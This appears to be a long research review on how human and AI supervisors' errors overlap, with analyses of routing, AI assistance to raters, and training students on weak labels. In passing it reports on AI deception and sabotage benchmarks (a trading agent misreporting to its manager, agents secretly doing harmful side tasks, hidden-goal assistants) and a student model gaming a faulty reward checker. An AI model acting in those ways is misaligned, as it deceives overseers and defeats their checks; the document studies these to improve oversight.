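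When a household robot task named specific objects and actions, the main difference between people and Sonnet was that people were more cautious. People correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused only one that people accepted.

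The pattern reversed in the insider trading part of Liar's Bench, where an AI trading agent reports to its manager and the judge decides whether the report is deceptive. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly, and people wrongly called two deceptive that Sonnet judged correctly. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed, and missed none that people caught.

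A difference in strictness may be easier to fix than a difference in knowledge. A developer might get some of the benefit of human raters by telling Sonnet to be more careful with household robots and less suspicious of financial reports. Instructions might also help on CulturalBench, where judges mark four proposed answers as true or false and usually only one is true. When Sonnet marked several answers as true, people were right in 96 of the 119 disagreements where only one side was right. When Sonnet marked exactly one as true, it was right in 133 of 153 such disagreements.

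The differences Xu and colleagues found look more like differences in skill. On questions that required searching for facts, all 12 items that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong needed only one fact, such as the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve. The items that only the model got right required linking several facts, for example to work out who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born.

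In transcripts of assistants with a hidden goal, people were better at noticing social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at noticing suspicious links and code. Their errors hardly overlapped, but this pattern is based on few cases, because the test set had only 60 of these transcripts and people and the model each judged more than 80% of them correctly.

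The evidence from SHADE-Arena is harder to interpret. Its transcripts show AI agents doing office work, and some of the agents are secretly pursuing a harmful second task. Xu and colleagues report that people noticed familiar kinds of fraud, while GPT-5-mini noticed departures from instructions, such as payments of the wrong amount. But 71 of the 106 transcripts were labelled deceptive, so always answering "suspicious" would be right about two thirds of the time. GPT-5-mini scored 57.8% on the test items and people scored 42.2%, both lower than that.

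The labels may be partly to blame. A transcript counted as deceptive only if the agent completed the harmful task, so a supervisor who correctly noticed a failed attempt would be marked wrong. High disagreement on these transcripts is a reason to study them further, but not yet good evidence that people can correct models on sabotage.

### How much models' errors overlap

A second model costs less than a committee of people, but the φ of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini suggests that it also corrects fewer errors. That figure comes from one pair of models, and other studies have compared many more.

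In the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues, two models that both missed a question were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate. On Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time overall. The regression implies a rate of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, while sharing a developer added about 2 points. On the other leaderboard, greater accuracy added about 5 points and sharing a developer added about 7.

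Using models from different companies does not guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, accounts for how much probability each model gives to each wrong answer. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that two models give to each option and adds the results. If both models give 70% to the same option and 10% to each of the other three, the total is 0.52. If they give 70% to different options, it is 0.16. The measure then corrects for chance as error consistency does.

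Part of this trend may arise because the few questions that strong models miss have especially tempting wrong options. The correction for chance doesn't account for this, or for the differences in question difficulty that Jo and colleagues studied.

Shared errors are a particular problem when one model grades another, because a judge that would make the same mistake is likely to accept it. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama got more of the same questions right when they were multiple-choice (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model).

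The same problem exists among newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

The models were right about 75% of the time on average. If 15 models with that accuracy erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time, so the shared errors lowered the majority's accuracy by roughly 14 points. Some of these errors came from faults in the test. Among the ten hardest questions, two depended on a document the models were not given, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself.

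Manrique and colleagues also report that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the rates for pairs of models on the leaderboards. If it is the share of the models that answered wrongly that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

Models of similar ability gave similar answers, whichever company made them. But the measure of similarity included agreement on right answers, and two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions. This similarity is therefore weak evidence that the best models share errors.

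### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Averaging several numerical estimates helps because some of their errors cancel out. If n judges have errors with the same variance, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This gives n when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. However many judges a developer adds, the result never exceeds 1/ρ.

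In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured the correlations between three language models' forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with already known outcomes. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The pairwise correlations were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77.

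Three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.3. This calculation assumes equal variance, which is reasonable here because the three models had similar average squared errors, from 0.161 to 0.183. Based on the published figures, averaging their forecasts should reduce the error to about 0.150, only slightly better than the best model's 0.161. The site's human community scored 0.084.

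Averaging also can't remove a bias that every model shares. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

The correlation of 0.77 does not necessarily show that the models reason alike, because every model's error depends on the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters choose their probabilities independently and at random, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the events happen. Their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The figure of 1.2 correctly describes how little averaging helps, but much of the shared error may come from uncertainty about the future.

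Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which would make three of them as informative as 1.9 to 2.5 independent ones. This suggests that people offer more variety than models do, but the comparison is fair only if the human studies measured errors in the same way. Spiro also compared human and model biases across five subject areas. They correlated at 0.87 on questions resolved before ChatGPT's release and at −0.28 on later ones, but neither figure is reliable because there were only five areas.

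On the safety tasks, where Sonnet's errors and a human committee's have a φ of 0.41, the same formula makes the pair roughly equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, compared with 1.25 for Sonnet and Gemini. These figures apply when a developer averages the judges' scores over many items, such as to estimate how often a model gives unsafe advice. They don't help the developer decide which judge to believe when the two disagree about a particular piece of advice.

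## Why routing and assistance recover little of the difference

In the study by Shi and colleagues, always choosing the better of Sonnet's answer and the human committee's would have scored 12.7 points higher than Sonnet alone. Researchers have tried to capture part of this gain in two ways. Routing picks between a finished human answer and a finished model answer to the same item. Assistance shows people some of the model's work before they answer. So far, routing has recovered only a small part of the possible gain, and assistance has often made that gain smaller.

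### How a router chooses

A router starts with a confidence score for each answer. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini each question 20 times, took its most common answer, and averaged the confidence it stated each time it gave that answer. People rated their own confidence on a slider from 0 to 100. Shi and colleagues used another common measure, how often a model's repeated answers agree.

These raw confidence numbers aren't comparable between people and models. A model that states 90% may be right 75% of the time, while a person who states 60% may be right 70%. Researchers therefore calibrate them, using items with known answers to convert each stated confidence into the accuracy that usually goes with it. Xu and colleagues set aside 634 of their 1,586 items for this.

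The researchers then set a threshold by trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on the same 634 items and keeping the one that gave the highest combined accuracy. For each new item, the router compares the model's confidence with this threshold. If the threshold is 0.62 and the model calls a piece of medical advice safe with a confidence of 0.55, the router uses the person's answer. Some routers also require the person to be confident, while others have no threshold and take the more confident answer.

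The result depends on one comparison:

gain over the model = share of items sent to people × (human accuracy − model accuracy on those items)

So the router has to find items on which people do better than the model, not just items that the model is likely to miss.

### Why calibrated confidence can fail

Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 items right. Model A's stated confidence is 70% on every item. Model B's is 90% on 60 items, of which it gets 54 right, and 40% on the other 40, of which it gets 16 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their accuracy matches their stated confidence at each level.

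The router can send items to a person who is right on 60% of the items in each group. With model A, a threshold sends the person either every item or none, so the best possible score is 70. With model B, the router keeps the 60 confident answers and sends the person the other 40 items, for a score of 54 + 24 = 78.

The models differ in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for model A and about 0.79 for model B.

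Calibration can't turn model A into model B, because the standard methods change the confidence scores but keep the answers in the same order, apart from some ties. AUROC depends only on that order. When Xu and colleagues calibrated their best confidence measure on 191 items, the calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.034, but AUROC only rose from 0.804 to 0.809.

In the data from Shi and colleagues, AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for the level of agreement among the human raters. Calibration reduced the error pooled across all datasets to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within a single dataset stayed at 0.14 to 0.18. A model can be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another, and these errors cancel out when the datasets are pooled.

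Good discrimination still isn't enough if the same items are hard for people and the model. In the example with model B, a person who was right on only 16 of the 40 uncertain items would add nothing. Xu and colleagues found something close to this. The 122 test items they selected for GPT-5-mini's low confidence were hard for both the model, which was right 37.7% of the time, and people, whose majority answer was right 35.2% of the time.

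Shi and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty is a good reason to ask a person on some tasks but not on others. They looked at items where at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, and counted the disagreements between Sonnet and people in which only one side was right. On questions about cultural knowledge, people were right in 33 of these and Sonnet in 17. On reasoning puzzles and humor, Sonnet was right in 17 and people in 11.

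### What routing achieved

The best routers that Xu and colleagues tested scored 69.3% on 952 items, against 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone. That is a net gain of three factual questions and one graduate-level science question. On the other six datasets, including three tests of deception detection, the routers' accuracy was identical to the model's. The routers used the model's answer on at least 93% of items.

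The study was far too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points. The researchers estimate its power at 5.4%, so if the true gain were that size, about one such study in 19 would find a significant difference. At the conventional 5% threshold, about one in 20 would find one even if there were no gain. The result is therefore compatible with no benefit, or with one somewhat larger than 0.4 points.

Shi and colleagues tested routing more broadly, across 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a calibration method and a pair of human and model answers. For each configuration they kept whichever routing rule did best on the test data, which should make routing look better than it is. Even so, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better single source, human or model.

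Some of the results in that average are real successes. The next table covers Sonnet and unassisted raters, with confidence measured by agreement between repeated answers. The router's score is again the score of the best of three rules, chosen on the test data.

| Task | Better single source | Router | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies a user preferred | 53.4% (Sonnet) | 53.2% | 70.4% |
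| Reasoning puzzles and humor | 49.2% (Sonnet) | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| Cultural knowledge | 72.8% (Sonnet) | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| Factual questions | 81.2% (Sonnet) | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Whether a message is deceptive | 46.9% (people) | 48.0% | 61.5% |
| When groups should be treated differently | 84.5% (Sonnet) | 81.0% | 91.4% |
| Whether a robot should carry out a task | 84.7% (people) | 79.3% | 88.3% |
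| Whether an AI agent is acting suspiciously | 68.9% (Sonnet) | 69.8% | 84.9% |

On factual questions, the router captured half of the possible gain. But Gemini alone scored 89.2% on the same questions, and adding people raised this only to 89.6%. A developer with access to both models would have done better by switching to Gemini than by adding a router.

On the robot tasks, the router beat Sonnet by one point but was 5.4 points worse than asking people every time. Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts. When it did, three unanimous raters could only tie with it, and the router settled ties in the model's favor. The router lost 39 human corrections this way on unsafe tasks alone.

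Across all test items, the best router for Sonnet scored 68.0%, a small but statistically significant improvement on Sonnet's 67.0%. The average of −0.3 is negative because it compares the router with the better source on each dataset, which is sometimes people. Using people for the robot tasks and for judging deceptive messages, and Sonnet for everything else, would have scored about 68.1% without measuring anyone's confidence. That split benefits from hindsight, but its score suggests that the routers learned little about individual items beyond what the type of task shows.

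Some routers hardly used people. One rule uses the confidence of both people and the model to predict whether each is right. For Gemini, it always chose the model's answer, so it missed all 418 items that only people got right. A rule that chose the more confident answer recovered 86 of these items, but its net gain was only about 28, so it must also have replaced about 58 of Gemini's correct answers with wrong ones.

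Shi and colleagues also tried routing without confidence. They gave GPT-5.4-mini a list of the kinds of question people had done better on in the study by Xu and colleagues, and had it assign each new question to a person or to itself. This scored about a point below GPT-5.4-mini alone, on average over the eight datasets. The patterns from the earlier study didn't carry over, or the model couldn't apply them consistently. When the researchers added a few examples to the instructions, the model changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles.

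Better measures of confidence may be possible. The researchers trained an estimator to predict whether answers from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, were right, based on the question, the model's reasoning and its answer. The estimator's average AUROC within datasets was 0.728. A prediction based on whether the model was right on four other attempts at the same question reached 0.860. This second method requires the answer key, so developers couldn't use it in practice, but it shows that the model's errors are more predictable than current measures indicate.

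### How assistance changes people's errors

Assistance aims instead to improve the human answers before anyone combines them. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument for it, but did not see Sonnet's confidence. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

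Assistance barely changed the human committees' overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But their errors changed a great deal. In the next table, the accuracies where the model was right, the assisted committees' shares and the error correlations are calculated from the published figures.

| Human committees | Compared with Sonnet: no help | Suggested answers | Compared with Gemini: no help | Subtasks |
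|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Only the humans right (share of all items) | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Error correlation (φ) | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

When raters saw suggested answers, their committees' errors overlapped with Sonnet's about as much as Gemini's did (φ between Gemini and Sonnet was 0.60). These raters had lost most of the advantage that people had over another model as second supervisors.

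Copying would produce this pattern. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 items and a person on 60, with independent errors, so the person corrects 18 of the model's 30 mistakes. If the person copies the model's answers on a random half of the items, the person's score rises from 60 to 65, but the number of corrections falls from 18 to 9. Measuring only the person's accuracy would suggest that the help had worked. Shi and colleagues found changes roughly as large as copying on a third to a half of the items would produce.

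For example, in a pair of replies about music and hormones, the original user preferred the one that asked about a movie, and so did all three raters who had no help. Sonnet's explanation criticised the movie question as out of place, and all three raters who read it chose the other reply. Gemini's subtasks included the question of whether the user had mentioned a movie, with "no" already filled in, and the three raters who saw them also chose the other reply. The criticism was reasonable without the earlier messages, but it still turned three correct answers into the error both models made.

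The subtasks were supposed to leave the difficult parts to people, but often people had nothing left to fill in. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

Some of the damage had other causes. On factual questions, suggested answers lowered the committees' accuracy by 26.3 points, probably in part because the assistant couldn't search the web, while the version of Sonnet used for comparison could. On a question about a Danish film director, Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters never saw it. They saw different partly completed chains of dates, and each arrived at a different wrong director. But both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by over 30 points on the questions about when groups should be treated differently, where people had done very badly alone.

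The researchers ran the three conditions as separate studies on a recruitment site, not as one randomised experiment, and their records don't establish that participants were assigned by chance. People who chose the assisted studies may have been more inclined to trust a model. Copying the model is still the most natural explanation, because accuracy rose where the model was right and fell where it was wrong. A simple difference in ability or effort wouldn't produce that pattern.

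Routing doesn't repair the loss. The router already uses the model's answer on most items, so more accurate raters help mainly on items the model gets wrong, and add little where it is right. When Shi and colleagues combined routing with suggested answers, the combined accuracy on items Sonnet got wrong was 7.2 points lower than with unassisted raters. When they combined routing with subtasks, the combined accuracy on items Gemini got wrong was 1.7 points lower than with unassisted raters, a difference that could be due to chance.

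### A smaller benefit, but no clear harm

Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. They tested assistance only on items where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, and showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on items it got wrong, from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.213).

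The researchers describe this as over-reliance, and people adopted a suggestion on 61% of the items that the model got wrong. But the usual test of over-reliance is whether people do worse with help than without it, and here they did slightly better, if anything. This result may differ from that of Shi and colleagues partly because people were already wrong on four fifths of these items, so they had little room to do worse. The second suggestion was also sometimes correct.

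Splitting questions into subtasks helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Majority accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on factual questions and from 37.5% to 62.5% on questions about long stories, but fell from 50% to 8.3% on graduate-level science. On deception detection, it fell from nine of 17 items correct without assistance to none. Each task had 20 items or fewer, so only the largest changes mean much.

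### Where combining worked

The best evidence that combining people and a model can beat either alone comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking model at Google DeepMind that searched the web, quoted evidence and judged whether a sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

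The model was right on 87.7% of sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. Using the model's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority's otherwise raised accuracy to 89.3%, significantly above the model alone (p = 0.012).

The routing worked because people were more accurate than the model on the sentences they received. The router sent them 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total, and they got 71.3% right, compared with 60.5% for the model. This raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model was slightly more accurate than people on low-confidence items.

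Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of assistance on the uncertain sentences, each with a separate group of raters. Raters who saw the model's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the model got wrong. Showing raters only the search results and quoted evidence avoided this. Their accuracy was 79.3% where the model was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters, and 64.0% compared with 61.5% where it was wrong, though the second difference could be chance. People who have to read the evidence themselves can still disagree with the model's conclusion. Showing raters a debate, with one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", neither helped nor did harm.

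With several evidence-assisted raters per sentence, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with practised raters, the combination scored 90.3% without assistance. Evidence no longer helped these raters, and showing them the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse.

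The threshold of 0.62 was chosen on the same sentences used to measure accuracy, so 89.3% is probably a little too high. But accuracy was higher than the model's alone across a range of thresholds, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

A system can also merge the two confidences into a new answer instead of choosing between the existing ones. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) studied this for image classification. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), the model in that paper implies conditions under which a team of people and AI does better than a team of only people or only models.

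A simplified example shows how merging a person's and a model's probabilities can beat even a perfect router. Suppose a blurry photo shows a dog. The person gives 50% to "cat", 40% to "dog" and 10% to "fox", while the model gives 10% to "cat", 40% to "dog" and 50% to "fox". A router can only pick "cat" or "fox", and both are wrong. Multiplying the two probabilities for each animal gives 0.05 for "cat", 0.16 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox", so the merged answer is "dog".

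This advantage disappears when there are only two options, such as safe and unsafe. If both options are equally likely beforehand, multiplying the probabilities always picks the more confident source's answer, as a simple router does. Multiplying also treats the two sources as independent, so when both make the same error, the combined answer is wrong and even more confident. The encouraging results for image classification may therefore not carry over to a supervisor who gives yes-or-no verdicts.

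### What the successes have in common

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, people and the AI together did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, they did worse together than the AI alone (−0.54). One of the experiments tested several tasks with the same design. On photos of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%.

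Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. In over 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the finding is mostly about assistance. The finding fits the fact-checking results well. The model was better overall, but the router picked out sentences on which people were better, and assistance helped people on those sentences. Few of the other tests met that condition, and it will become harder to meet as models improve, unless the human raters are specialists.

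The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options (−0.27), as most supervisors do. They showed a gain on tasks like writing or drawing (0.19), but it could be due to chance.

The overall results are similar with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed a later and almost entirely separate set of experiments with generative AI. People and AI together again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allowed the second comparison. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but that analysis was exploratory. AI agents selected the papers for the review and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers.

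People may also need to find out when the model was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In experiments that told participants whether their answers were right, AI explanations were associated with gains over the better of the person or the AI alone. In experiments that didn't, they were associated with losses. The researchers call the evidence tentative because few experiments varied the feedback directly. Such feedback also requires reliable reference answers, which are easy to supply in a laboratory but often missing where developers most need supervision.

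## What shared errors do to a model trained on both kinds of labels

A router that picks the wrong answer gets one item wrong, but a student trained on a wrong label may repeat the mistake on every similar item. The wrong label can also do no damage, if enough correct labels on similar items outweigh it. The outcome depends largely on whether the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern that the student can learn.

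### Scattered errors and patterned errors

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 pieces of medical advice and has a 20% chance of mislabeling each one, independently of the others. If 25 of them recommend a dangerous dose of the same painkiller, the supervisor will label about 5 of those "safe". The chance that it labels most of the 25 "safe" is about 1 in 2,700, so a student that treats similar advice alike will almost certainly learn that the dose is dangerous.

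Now suppose the supervisor calls 200 dangerous herbal remedies safe and gets everything else right. The labels are still 80% accurate, but the rule "herbal remedies are safe" predicts them better than the correct answers do. More labels from the same supervisor will only reinforce this rule in the student.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this difference at OpenAI. They trained large models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones and measured

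performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half on language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2.

In an appendix, the researchers kept the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed which ones were wrong. They started from correct labels and flipped those of random items, the longest items or the shortest items. In other versions, they flipped the labels of the items on which a model trained on correct labels was least sure, or most confidently right. Students trained on these equally accurate sets of labels performed very differently. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout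 training and did not learn the errors. When the wrong labels were on the longest items, students soon began to copy them. Students trained on labels from a real weak model often improved at first, then began to copy its errors.

Another test made the supervisor trivial to copy by adding its label to every prompt. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A training method that encourages the student to make confident predictions recovered about 0.8 on the original tasks but only 0.046 in this test.

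These models are now several generations old, and most of the error patterns were artificial. The main results may also be too optimistic about human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that future models may be very good at imitating people's mistakes, whereas their student models were poor at imitating those of small models.

### When the student can seek out the errors

Later experiments found the same difference in reinforcement learning, where a student model writes answers and an automatic checker rewards the ones it accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a checker designed to make mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slowed learning. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format also mostly slowed learning, because the student learned to avoid that format.

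Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the student stopped improving at a lower level. When the word was "python", the student learned to write code-like text with a made-up result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. A checker can have a very low error rate at the start of training and still cause this, because the student gradually produces more of whatever the checker wrongly accepts.

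*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. But random errors can still do harm. In one of the studies, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% flipped.

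A student trained on a fixed set of labels can't search for errors in this way. These results are good evidence that error patterns matter, but the same patterns would probably do less damage in ordinary labels.

### Which errors a student can learn

A pattern is harmful only if the student can represent it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out the consequences for several supervisors and a simple kind of student, one whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels. In the main case,

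student's error = error left after training on correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

with both errors measured as average squares. They give an example in which supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The less accurate of two supervisors can even be the better teacher, if most of its errors are of a kind the student can't learn. The result doesn't cover full training of a language model, which isn't linear in this sense.

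An experiment by Goel and colleagues somewhat supports the idea that the pairing matters. They trained each of three student models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on labels from each of four smaller supervisors across 15 language tasks, in 180 training runs. Students gained less on tasks where their errors before training were more similar to the supervisor's, and the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85.

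Much of that correlation reflects differences in accuracy. It weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. The researchers didn't change similarity directly, so something else about the tasks could explain the relationship.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
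| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Perfect chooser between the supervisor and the student trained on correct labels | 89.2% |

The last row shows that the supervisors still knew things the students didn't learn even from correct labels. It covers test items that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong. The student trained on the supervisor's labels got 42.2% of these right. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the supervisor passed on. Some of it may be luck, since two training runs of the same model can easily give different answers to a hard question.

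Every supervisor in this experiment was a model, so it did not test whether the same relationship holds for people. If it does, human labels could be more useful to a student than their accuracy suggests, because a model's errors overlap less with people's errors than with other models' errors.

### Keeping only the labels on which two supervisors agree

A developer with both human and model labels could discard the items on which the two labels disagree. Suppose the labels are yes or no, and the human and the model are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree on 68% of items, so 4 ÷ 68, or 5.9%, of the agreed labels are wrong.

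Now suppose their errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.4. The excess joint error is φ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.064. With the accuracies fixed, this raises both kinds of agreement by 6.4 points:

- both right: 64% + 6.4% = 70.4%
- both wrong: 4% + 6.4% = 10.4%
- agreed: 70.4% + 10.4% = 80.8%
- wrong share of agreed labels: 10.4 ÷ 80.8 = 12.9%

| φ | Both right | Both wrong | Items kept | Kept labels that are wrong |
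|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 5.9% |
| 0.4 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 80.8% | 12.9% |
| 0.6 | 73.6% | 13.6% | 87.2% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 100% | 20.0% |

Shi and colleagues measured a φ of about 0.4 between people and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.6 between Sonnet and Gemini. At these accuracies, using people instead of another model as the second supervisor would lower the share of wrong labels from 15.6% to 12.9%.

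The filter removes every error that only one supervisor makes and keeps every joint error. At a φ of 0.4, this raises the share of joint errors from 10.4% of the original items to 12.9% of the training set.

Keeping only the examples where the person and the model agree can make a strong shared bias worse. Suppose each calls 90% of dangerous herbal advice safe, and their errors are otherwise independent. Both are wrong on 81% of this advice and both are right on 1%. After filtering, almost 99% of the remaining labels on this advice are wrong, so the student model is even less likely to learn that it is dangerous.

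In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) ran a training experiment that compared their own method with an agreement filter that used two weak models as supervisors. Their method uses a small neural network to estimate whether each label from a weak model is correct, based on the weak model's activations at the end of its answer. They trained this network on one set of questions with known answers, then used it to choose labels on other sets. The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, with the same number of training items for each kind of label.

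| Training labels | OLMo 2 13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels on which two models agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Weak labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Agreement slightly helped the OLMo student and slightly hurt the Qwen one. Filtering by trust worked nearly as well as training on correct labels. On these tests, five of the eight students showed no statistically detectable difference between the two, one did better with the trust filter, and two did better with correct labels.

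The trust filter also tends to pick easier items. In chess puzzles, training on randomly chosen labels with the same mix of difficulty produced part of the gain for the smaller students, but none of it for those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. For the larger students, at least, the filter seems to do more than pick easy items.

This method can't replace the agreement filter for human labels as it stands, because developers have no equivalent of a model's activations for a person. It also worked less well when moved to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. A trust function learns from reference answers, so if those answers share a bias with the weak model, the function would probably learn to trust the biased labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

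### Looking for a rule that holds for every supervisor

Another approach keeps all the labels but looks for a rule that works equally well for each source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate this with photos of cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in one country's photos stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies by country, but the link between cows and their shape doesn't. A student that relies only on shape should still recognise a cow on a beach.

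They call each source of data an environment. The method looks for features from which the same final rule is the best possible one in every environment. Their practical version minimises

sum over environments of [error + λ × (slope)²]

The slope is how quickly the error in that environment would change if we scaled the rule's output slightly up or down. A slope of zero means no such adjustment would reduce that error. The constant λ sets how much weight stability gets compared with accuracy.

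A developer could treat each supervisor's labels as an environment. Suppose a person and a model both rate how dangerous medical advice is. The person underrates the danger of herbal remedies, the model underrates the danger of advice that cites a study, and both underrate the danger of advice that sounds familiar. Their shared bias resembles the effect of believable conclusions in logic problems.

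| Feature of the advice | Weight in the person's labels | Weight in the model's labels | Ordinary training on both | Weights that are the same for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a dangerous dose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends a herbal remedy | −0.3 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Cites a study | 0 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Sounds familiar | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

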